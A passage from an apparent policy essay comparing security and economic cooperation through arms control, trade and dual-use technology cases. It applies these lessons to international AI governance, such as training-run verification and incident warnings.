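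Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion is a striking case. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Only very intrusive inspections could have convinced the United States that the programmes had stopped, and the United States was also trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown. Saddam lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, so inspecting either one risked exposing him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Recordings of Iraqi meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime, while senior Americans took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

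Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the disclosure problem the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war. That goes further than the evidence, since a government that wanted Saddam gone might not have settled for disarming him. But the case shows that a state can resist inspectors even when it has no forbidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers found warships easier to limit than aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, where spies and journalists could see it. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so checking a limit on bombers would have required inspectors inside the factories. France insisted on inspections for land and air forces. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it feared that France, on discovering this, would stop trusting its promise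 of protection against Germany.

Negotiations over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty show that a better inspection method can help. The treaty abolished a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles whose mobile launchers could evade satellites. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets. The final agreement allowed monitoring at one missile factory on each side, and American engineers devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones. By then, the Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the failed talks and the successful ones, so the sensor does not fully explain the agreement.

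Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare", but they do not count how often rivals tried to limit arms or how often they succeeded. They report that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This share shows that the cases are important, but it does not show that the disclosure problem caused 40% of all arming. Most agreements date from after 1950, which they tentatively attribute to satellites and electronic spying.

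### Good compliance and shallow agreements

States usually comply with the treaties they sign. Some legal scholars and political scientists, known as the managerial school, concluded that punishment matters little and that most violations come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes than the others, and decides that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that those orchestras chose easier pieces.

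Governments choose which treaties to join, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and his colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, or how much it changes what states do. States can comply perfectly with a shallow agreement because they would gain little by breaking it.

In one example, two states would each set tariffs of 100% if they had no agreement. The threat of returning to high tariffs for two rounds is enough to sustain a 5% cut. But even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as cuts deepen. Deeper agreements therefore need stronger enforcement, on missiles as well as tariffs.

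The strategic arms agreements of the 1970s look shallow by this standard. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based long-range missile launchers at roughly their existing number, allowed more submarine missiles and did little to stop the two sides from improving their weapons. SALT II would have cut launchers and bombers but allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. The superpowers' compliance with such limits is weak evidence that they could have kept stricter ones.

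Later agreements went deeper. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and START, signed in 1991, cut strategic warheads by about 40%. Downs and his colleagues hesitate over these treaties because the Soviet system was collapsing. If the new leaders would have cut their forces anyway, comparing the treaties with earlier Soviet plans exaggerates what the treaties achieved. But that is not a reason to dismiss every success. The Soviet Union still existed when it signed the INF Treaty, and accepting inspectors was a considerable departure from its past practice.

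The interwar naval treaty was ambitious, and its members cheated. Downs and colleagues note that two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and that a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%. They also cite research finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. This finding is in tension with Coe and Vaynman's view that spying was good enough to enforce the limits. Spies could count large ships but not weigh them, and small excesses mattered less than an extra battleship would have. Downs and colleagues also mention the battleship *Yamato*, but it is a weaker example because Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

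Trade agreements faced the same difficulty, and governments responded by strengthening enforcement as the agreements deepened. Under the GATT, the accused government could block a ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. From 1995 the WTO set deadlines and made retaliation automatic if the offender neither stopped nor paid compensation, unless all members agreed to reject it. Setting aside the events around the Soviet collapse, Downs and his colleagues find the best examples of steadily deepening cooperation in trade and European integration.

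Members still broke trade rules regularly. The European Community subsidised oilseed producers, the United States restricted sugar imports, and Japan kept out foreign beef and citrus fruit. These governments understood the rules but had domestic producers to satisfy. Downs and his colleagues suggest that leaders deliberately keep penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them protect an important industry in bad times.

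### Allies and adversaries

Lipson's argument that security cooperation is hard concerns adversaries, so NATO, an alliance, is not a clear counterexample. Since 1949 its members have built a joint command and planned together for war, which goes well beyond most trade agreements. But an ally that breaks its word may fail to help or spend too little on defence, and is unlikely to use the other members' restraint to attack them. When France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, the others moved the headquarters to Belgium and continued the joint command without it.

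The United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries when they set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They agreed to modernise it in 1971. It lasted because neither side could gain much by sabotaging a channel it might need to prevent an accidental war. The hotline shows that security cooperation can be easy when cheating brings no advantage, as one would expect from Jervis's conditions.

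Strategic arms limits are a harder test. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, argues that verified treaties kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse and left both sides safer. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, finds that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. That shared interest may have made cooperation easier than we would expect between states that were only enemies. But Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, already wrote of the collapse of the Cold War arms control regime. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting strategic forces, for five years in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

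Detecting a violation did not always bring a quick response. The American effort to correct one Soviet violation, a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty limiting missile defences, lasted from 1983 to 1993, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018). The institute, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues in its 2026 paper that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If that is right, an arms treaty can remain in force after the other side stops complying, so its survival is weak evidence of cooperation.

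Economic institutions have broken down too. WTO members opened the Doha round of trade talks in 2001 and never completed it, mainly because they disagreed about farm trade and about how far developing countries should open their markets. The United States later blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, which since December 2019 has had too few members to hear cases. A government that loses a dispute can now postpone authorised retaliation indefinitely by appealing. This removed much of the enforcement that the WTO's deeper rules depended on, by Downs's argument.

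The tariff conflicts since 2018 show the weakness of trade rules and why governments can tolerate it. American tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods took effect in July 2018, and China imposed tariffs on a similar amount of American goods the same day. In April 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, and in May they agreed to lower them. The damage was large, but neither side lost the ability to retaliate or negotiate.

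Comparing trade among allies with arms control among enemies also exaggerates the difference between trade and arms control. Most of the GATT's leading members were American allies. The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes found trade harder to agree on than arms. In 1972 they signed both SALT I and a trade agreement. The arms limits took effect that year, but the trade agreement never did, because Congress tied lower tariffs to freer emigration and the Soviet government rejected the terms in 1975. The United States and China, by contrast, trade enormously under WTO rules but have no treaty limiting their nuclear forces.

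### The best-supported version

The record least supports the idea that states break security agreements more often than economic ones. GATT members cheated frequently, and no study discussed here compares violation rates in the two areas while adjusting for how much each agreement required.

Security agreements between adversaries are probably rarer than economic agreements, but nobody has a good count of the deals that governments wanted and failed to make. Coe and Vaynman's cases make it plausible that the disclosure problem prevented some of those deals.

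The treaty record best supports the claim that security agreements between adversaries tend to be shallower than economic ones. Rivals have often limited only the weapons they could monitor from a distance, and set those limits close to their existing plans. Trade agreements among many states, by contrast, became steadily more demanding for half a century. The measurements behind this comparison are crude, and the INF Treaty is an exception.

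## How have institutions handled earlier technologies with civilian and military uses?

A rival's weapons are harder to monitor from a distance when they have civilian counterparts, because an observer can see a rocket or a chemical plant without knowing what it is for. But dual use alone cannot explain why arms control talks fail, since almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart and governments have limited some of these technologies but not others.

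Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the variation by two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Coe had earlier described the disclosure problem, and *Dual Use Deception* examines which technologies make it worst.

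### Distinguishability and integration

To judge how easily a technology's military versions can be told apart from its civilian ones, Vaynman and Volpe consider its physical features, how far military and civilian production overlap, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could turn a civilian version into a weapon. A battleship is easy to distinguish from a freighter because it has heavy guns and armour, and shipyards build it differently. Chemical weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian chemicals. The nerve agent sarin is a clear, odourless liquid, as is ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, and many commercial plants could switch quickly to making chemical warfare agents.

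Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheaply people can adopt it. An inspector at a uranium plant learns about a country's nuclear programme but little about its tanks or aircraft. An inspector at a drone factory might learn the weak points of drones that the agreement doesn't cover, the design of a valuable commercial power system, and how many military drones the country could build in a war.

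Low distinguishability creates what Vaynman and Volpe call a detection constraint, because states need closer monitoring, often by inspectors on the ground. High integration creates a disclosure constraint, because those inspectors would see too much. States can usually cope with one of these constraints. If a technology is isolated, they can let inspectors in, and if its military version is easy to recognise, they can rely on satellites and spies. In what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", the military version is hard to recognise and the technology is in use everywhere, so states need inspectors but cannot risk admitting them.

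They tested the argument on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. They scored each one high or low on both properties and then studied treaties, failed talks and government documents. Five technologies changed category over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

| Combination | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
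| Easy to distinguish, low integration | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish, low integration | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to distinguish, high integration | 16 | 16, of which victors imposed 3 on defeated countries | Combat aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish, high integration (the dead zone) | 5 | 1 | Space technology after 1970 |

A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart over time, as happened with rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles. The United States therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown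 larger and still launched from well-known surface pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Other scholars credit satellites with making these agreements possible. Vaynman and Volpe add that satellite monitoring also depended on being able to tell missiles from space rockets in the photographs.

Arms control in space, by contrast, became harder as the technology developed. When the superpowers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, satellites were few and specialised, and American officials thought they could spot a violation without inspections. In the 1970s crewed spaceflight shifted to space stations and the vehicles that served them, which could rendezvous with other spacecraft in many ways. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armies and businesses also came to depend on satellites.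 Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American systems.

Many conventional weapons are widely used but easy to recognise, and governments have limited them through agreements that restrict what inspectors see. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let inspectors examine tanks and aircraft, but only at certain times and places.

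Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 episodes, moderate support in one, and no clear evidence either way in five. These totals are less decisive than they look, partly because the two scholars both assigned the scores and judged whether each outcome fitted the theory. Motor vehicles count as strong support because no agreement limits them, although states may never have wanted one. The dead zone contains only five episodes, so recoding one or two would noticeably change the findings.

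Chemical and biological technology pose a deeper problem for Vaynman and Volpe's theory. They score the same, because each has few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet chemical weapons have a treaty with intrusive inspections and biological weapons do not. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by asking whether military or commercial concerns dominated each negotiation, and they place biological technology in the dead zone and chemical technology outside it. This is a reasonable reading of the history, but it uses the negotiations to classify the cases whose outcomes the theory is meant to explain.

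The list also leaves out components and means of production. By Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, semiconductors and high-performance computers would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They exclude such technologies partly because states had little reason to limit them by mutual agreement, and including them would have made the theory look stronger. The study is therefore less useful for understanding controls on the inputs to a weapon than limits on the weapon itself.

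The framework is still a good guide to which obstacle negotiators will face. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. For technologies there, they suggest restricting use instead of possession. Observers can detect an attack more easily than a hidden capability, but only after the attack has caused damage.

### Coal and steel

After the First World War, the victors treated German heavy industry as a security problem. The Treaty of Versailles limited arms manufacture, and Allied inspectors had to distinguish general-purpose machinery from machinery for making weapons. Germany had about 7,000 factories, many of which could produce both civilian and military goods. Vaynman and Volpe describe one firm that made artillery under the guise of railway work. Inspectors left much of the country's machinery in place and had to keep returning, often unannounced, to check that nobody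 had converted it to make weapons.

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority. The European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* reproduces his promise that this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951.

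France wanted secure access to German coal and some control over an industry that had armed its enemy. West Germany wanted to escape the occupying powers' restrictions on that industry and regain the standing of a sovereign state. The European Coal and Steel Community governed coal and steel whatever their final use, so nobody had to decide whether a steel plate was for a bridge or a tank, a problem the Versailles inspectors had failed to solve.

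The Community's monitoring was also commercial. The High Authority could require firms to report their production and prices, and its officials could check the reports with the same powers as national tax inspectors. It could fine a firm up to 1% of its annual turnover for lying or withholding information, and it had to keep firms' trade secrets confidential. Competitors also watched one another. German steelmakers pursued a legal dispute for five years because Italy would not publish its road haulage rates. The Community's court heard 226 coal and steel cases in its first decade.

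Governments nevertheless ignored many of the rules. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) calls the organisation "mainly a paper tiger". Members voted to remove tariffs and quotas in 1953, but none existed. France kept controlling its domestic steel prices in violation of the treaty. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms were breaking its pricing rules. It tried to let them deviate from their published prices by 2.5%, but the court ruled that this broke the treaty. When a glut of coal caused a crisis in 1959, the three largest members refused to let the High Authority manage it.

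Alter and Steinberg attribute this mainly to changed circumstances. Governments created the European Coal and Steel Community to share scarce coal and steel and to stop Germany from exploiting its dominance. But American coal became cheap, steel was never critically scarce, and German industry did not dominate the market. They still think the Community mattered politically because it assured neighbouring countries that Germany would not become an abusive power again. It may therefore have succeeded as a security institution while failing as an economic one. That is hard to prove, since American troops in Germany and a shared fear of the Soviet Union would also have kept France and West Germany at peace.

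The bargain depended on the occupation. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (1996) argues that it was really struck between West Germany and the United States. Jean Monnet, who led the French delegation, wanted German steel companies to sell their coal mines and needed the American high commissioner to make them do it. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *America’s role in the creation of Europe’s postwar prosperity*, Robert Bowie, an American lawyer working for the high commissioner, negotiated the break-up with the German government while helping to draft the treaty's two articles on competition.

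France also had a weak alternative. Monnet expected the Americans to raise or abolish the limits on German steel production anyway, so France was exchanging a control it would soon lose for one that might last. French officials also planned for the Allies' military security board to keep supervising what German firms made from finished steel after the treaty took effect, so they were not relying on the new Community alone.

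### Nuclear energy

Under the NPT of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to show that they were not making any. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear energy and were promised help in developing it, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate disarmament.

Inspections were necessary because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The CIA warned in 1957 that a country with a fairly large civilian programme would need relatively little extra investment to start making weapons. Spies and satellites could often find a nuclear plant but rarely reveal what was happening inside.

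Every nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make and possible to count. Inspectors can therefore detect a weapons program sooner by tracking this material than by searching for finished weapons. Governments declare their stocks, and the IAEA checks the accounts, takes measurements, and installs seals and cameras. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb and aims to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within a month. If a country needs longer than that to turn the material into a weapon, other governments have some time to respond.

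The disclosure problem was manageable because nuclear plants reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But Vaynman and Volpe find no sign in the records of these discussions that the officials feared wider military damage. The officials also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. President Lyndon Johnson offered that year to open American civilian plants to the IAEA as well, to answer the complaint that inspections would put other countries' nuclear firms at a disadvantage.

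Nine states now have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, while North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors also missed a secret programme in Iraq, an NPT member, until after the 1991 Gulf War because they had concentrated on the sites Iraq declared. In 1997 the IAEA's members approved a stronger inspection agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but each state decides whether to accept it.

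Help with civilian technology can also undermine the restraint it is meant to encourage. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used it to make plutonium for the nuclear device it exploded in 1974. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on their sales. A reactor is useful as a reward for restraint only if the supplier can keep some control over what happens to the fuel.

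It is hard to tell how much civilian benefits contributed to the NPT's success. Some scholars think the superpowers colluded to stop others from getting the bomb and coerced reluctant states into joining. Many members were under American or Soviet protection, and others probably never wanted nuclear weapons. The treaty gave these states a way to prove their restraint, but this does not show that reactors and fuel persuaded them to accept the treaty.

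### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, had to regulate a much larger civilian industry. Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. Negotiators then had to work out how to inspect thousands of commercial plants without exposing trade secrets or unrelated military work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by how much legitimate use each one has. Sarin, which has almost none, is under the tightest controls, while phosgene, a poison gas that industry uses in large quantities, is under lighter ones. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country. The host must let inspectors in but can lock away documents and cover sensitive equipment.

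Chemical firms initially wanted to avoid intrusive monitoring under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but governments persuaded them to accept it. In many countries, the firms already answered to domestic safety and environmental inspectors. By the 1990s the technology was also old and widespread, so an inspector was unlikely to discover much that would help a competitor. Industry representatives helped write the procedures that protected firms' secrets. Firms had a further incentive to support the convention because it restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

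Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. The inspection system has been less effective against a determined violator such as Syria, which joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments are more willing to create a right to inspect an adversary than to use it.

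The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans all biological weapons but has no inspections. Vaynman and Volpe note that the United States had already decided to end its own programme, saw little military value in such weapons, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have few reasons to cheat. The Soviet Union instead ran a large secret programme. In Prisoner's Dilemma terms, American officials had misjudged the Soviet payoff from cheating, and there were no inspectors who might have corrected the mistake.

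From 1995, negotiators tried to add a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would require declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would endanger national security and confidential business information without reliably catching cheats, and the talks collapsed that year. Biotechnology companies had opposed intrusive inspections. Unlike most chemical firms, they worked in a fast-moving field where a new process or genetically modified organism could be a company's main source of value.

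Commercial secrecy was one of several reasons. The United States also had secret research on defending against biological attack, which newspapers exposed in September 2001. Inspectors of biological plants also have no material like plutonium to count. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, so a violator could destroy the evidence before an inspection and replace it later. Biological weapons would therefore have been harder to monitor than nuclear ones even if industry had welcomed inspectors.

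### Export controls

Governments can also restrain a rival by agreeing with other suppliers not to sell it what it needs. The United States and its allies did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in 1950. Its members restricted trade for a military purpose, keeping common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products that they would not sell freely to the Soviet bloc.

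CoCom's members faced a Prisoner's Dilemma among themselves. Each wanted to keep advanced machine tools from the Soviet Union, but any one of them could profit by selling if the others held back. As Vaynman and Volpe point out, the seller violates such an agreement, not the buyer. CoCom therefore needed its members to police their own companies and did not need inspectors in Soviet factories.

A member that wanted to make an exception had to ask the committee, and any other member could refuse. National customs and licensing officials applied the controls. The United States had considerable leverage, since its allies depended on it for defence and, under a 1951 law, it could cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Even so, Britain and other European members wanted more trade with the East, and in 1954 they obtained much shorter lists of controlled goods.

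CoCom slowed the flow of technology but could not stop it. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and a subsidiary of the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. They misdescribed the equipment to the licensing authorities, and CoCom learned of the sale only when an insider reported it in late 1985. American politicians blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the Soviet navy had begun to reduce their noise before the equipment arrived. The case shows that a commercial violation can go unnoticed for years and have military effects.

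CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. Members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods but make their own licensing decisions. If one member refuses to sell a highly sensitive item, another may still sell it and inform the rest afterwards. Changes to the lists require consensus, so Russia can block them. Since 2022, several members have introduced controls on their own instead.

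Wassenaar's control lists have been useful, and many governments copy them into national law. But Wassenaar requires far less of its members than CoCom did, because they no longer share an enemy. CoCom's members relied on one another for protection and accepted strict commitments aimed at a narrow target. Wassenaar's larger membership has conflicting interests, and could agree on which goods were sensitive but not on which countries should be denied them.

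### When commerce paid for restraint

Economic benefits helped to secure restraint when one party could both grant and withdraw those benefits. The United States could lift occupation controls, supply reactors and fuel, or threaten to cut aid. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could restrict trade with non-members. A benefit that a country could buy elsewhere would have had much less influence, as France found when American coal made its access to German mines less valuable.

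Restraint was also easier to maintain when it barely affected most of the industry. Power companies can operate reactors without building bombs, and chemical firms lost almost no business by giving up nerve gas. CoCom's controls were harder to maintain because exporters lost sales, while the whole alliance shared the security benefit.

A large civilian industry did not always prevent inspections. Chemical manufacturing was as widespread as biotechnology, yet its firms helped design their own inspections. The difference was that inspectors could learn fewer secrets worth stealing from chemical plants than from biotechnology firms. This can change as an industry ages, so a technology too secret to inspect in one decade may become easier to inspect in a later one.

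Military power supported most of these economic bargains. West Germany was under occupation when it accepted the Schuman Plan, and CoCom's members relied on American protection, as did many of the states that gave up nuclear weapons. These cases are weak evidence that trade benefits could persuade two equal rivals to limit a weapon they both want. The Chemical Weapons Convention did bind the United States and Russia, but the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, without either having to pay the other.

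## Which features of AI resemble a security problem, and which an economic one?

The inspections that worked for nuclear and chemical technology covered a limited set of materials. AI is much broader, and governments could negotiate about parts of it that have little in common. A shared safety test for medical software is close to ordinary trade, while a limit on training the most powerful models is closer to arms control. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe classes AI as a general purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, because it has many uses and makes further inventions possible. Dafoe adds that some general purpose technologies also become essential to military power.

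The table scores six issues on the features that made cooperation easier or harder in earlier cases. The last issue concerns model weights, the numbers set during training that a computer needs to run the model. The scores are rough judgements, because governments have little experience of keeping or breaking agreements on most of these issues.

| Issue | Loss from being cheated | Detection lag | Chance of decisive advantage | Distinguishability | Integration |
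|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product standards | Small | Short | Close to zero | High | High |
| Exchange of testing methods | Small for most tests, large for tests of weapons skills | Long | Low | Low for weapons skills | Medium |
| Incident warnings | Small to medium | Short for public failures, long for hidden ones | Close to zero | Medium | High |
| Limits on large training runs | Large | Medium for one big site, long for scattered computing | Disputed | Low | High |
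| Military use | Large | Long, often until an attack | Disputed | Low | High |
| Theft or transfer of model weights | Large | Long, and the loss is permanent | Low unless the thief has more chips | Low | High |

Product standards look like a trade issue, while training limits, military use and the theft of weights look like security issues. Testing methods and incident warnings lie in between, and which kind of issue they resemble more depends largely on what the partners share. Integration is fairly high in every row of the table, so it cannot explain the differences by itself. It causes problems mainly where checking compliance requires inspecting another party's systems.

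### Standards, tests and warnings

Suppose two countries agree on the tests that software for reading X-rays must pass, and one of them then adds requirements for foreign products only. The foreign makers lose sales and notice within months, and their government can impose similar requirements in return. Nobody has to inspect a laboratory, because anyone can buy the product. Armies may use similar software, but the standard covers only what firms sell to hospitals.

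Governments still argue over whose standards to adopt. World Trade Organization rules tell members to use international standards, to stop them from favouring their own firms through domestic ones. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that this has given China cover to make foreign companies follow standards that Chinese organisations had pushed through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. They consider such misuse exceptional. Arguments over standards are disputes over terms, of the kind Fearon found in trade talks, and the losing side can survive them.

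They mainly ask whether rivals such as the United States and China can work together on technical AI safety, meaning research that makes AI systems safer or easier to govern. This is riskier than cooperating on product standards, but rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. American and Chinese researchers also work together. From 2017 to at least 2022, most American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author, but those that did were most often written with colleagues in China.

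Bucknall and colleagues judge each area of research by four risks. The work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might expose secrets outside AI, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid, or let the rival do direct harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret entry point) in shared software.

| Area | Example | Why sharing may be safe | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
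| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing a training run used | The methods can confirm facts that both sides already know | Developers may reveal hardware secrets or hide a backdoor |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | They record existing knowledge | Governments may bend them to suit their own firms |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Some testing software reveals nothing sensitive | The same computers can train dangerous models |
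| Evaluations | Measuring how well a model can hack | Tests for bias or false statements reveal little | Techniques for testing a model can also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find verification research and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. They do not rank the areas further or advise against cooperating on the harder two.

Their favourable view of verification covers research but not inspections. Helping a rival design a monitoring device is a much smaller step than letting it install one in a data centre, and they warn that inspectors could learn about the hardware and its security. They also leave assessing the benefits of cooperation in each area to later work. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain nothing new, so an agreement on them could easily be shallow.

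Methods for evaluating a model's safety can become military or commercial assets, because testers try to draw out the model's best performance to find out whether it is dangerous. Researchers discovered that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. A government that shares such a technique cannot take it back, and may never learn whether its partner is using it to improve a model's hacking skills. Catching a partner that withholds its best methods is just as hard. Neither problem matters much when testing for biased answers, so the table splits the row on evaluations.

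Incident warnings are somewhat like the Cold War hotline. If a faulty model disrupts a bank in one country, a warning lets other countries check their own banks. A country that sends warnings and receives none reveals some of its weaknesses, but it can still defend itself. However, public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, so a partner could conceal a failure inside a company or ministry for a long time. If a hospital and a defence ministry run the same model, a full account of a failure at the hospital would also point to a military weakness. Governments can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on which incidents to report, in how much detail and to whom.

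### What monitors can see of a training run

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The largest runs require thousands of advanced chips, fast connections between them, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Monitors can use satellites to find the data centers and their power supplies. Few companies make the chips, so their sales records can help monitors estimate how many a country has. A large run also takes time, so monitors have a chance to discover it before the model is ready.

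It is much harder to see what the chips are computing. The same cluster can serve paying customers in the morning and train a military model in the afternoon. A developer can also divide a training run among several companies or countries so that no single site looks suspicious.

Algorithmic progress is even harder to observe, because it happens in people's heads and in code. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a training run at the treaty's limit would produce a model that would have needed eight times the limit when governments signed. The limit would no longer prevent what it was meant to, even though nobody had cheated. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it.

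*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing and allow monitoring of it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter secretly, and a joint secretariat would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access when they did not match. The agreement would warn each country of what the other was building without stopping either's progress, and so reduce the risk of a costly emergency response to a surprise.

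Even this modest agreement faces the disclosure problem. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might examine how a cluster's chips are connected and how heavily they are used. The same checks could show them how fast the country can mobilise computing power and which sites serve its intelligence services. Daley places large computing clusters between two of Vaynman and Volpe's examples: missile silos, which satellites can recognise, and biotechnology plants, where legal and illegal work look alike.

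Daley argues that better technology may not solve this, because although it could let monitors see more while intruding less, it also lets them infer more from the same data. A series of routine reports on chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Power failures in the record could show how reliable the country's computing is, and matching the reports with satellite images and job advertisements would reveal more. The inspected country also has to consider what future AI systems might find in data that monitors collect today.

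A government that worries about spying gives monitors less access, which leaves its rival less certain of compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which makes the government worry more about spying.

Scientists cannot settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. American opponents of the ban also pointed out that it was physically possible to muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was. Critics of an AI agreement could likewise cite every imaginable way to divide or disguise a training run.

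Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to reveal whether a country has complied and as little else as possible, and to let the country check what monitors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but not against a determined government. Daley also recommends joint testing before negotiators harden their positions. Scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban, which is far too slow for AI.

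No AI agreement has yet tested this argument. The sensor that helped verify the INF Treaty is a partial counterexample, since it revealed little beyond whether a party was complying. But missile designs changed slowly, whereas AI improves both the activity under inspection and the tools for interpreting the results. Detection may also come too late. Daley writes that monitors provide "information, not a warning" if they discover a forbidden training run after the developer has trained and copied the model.

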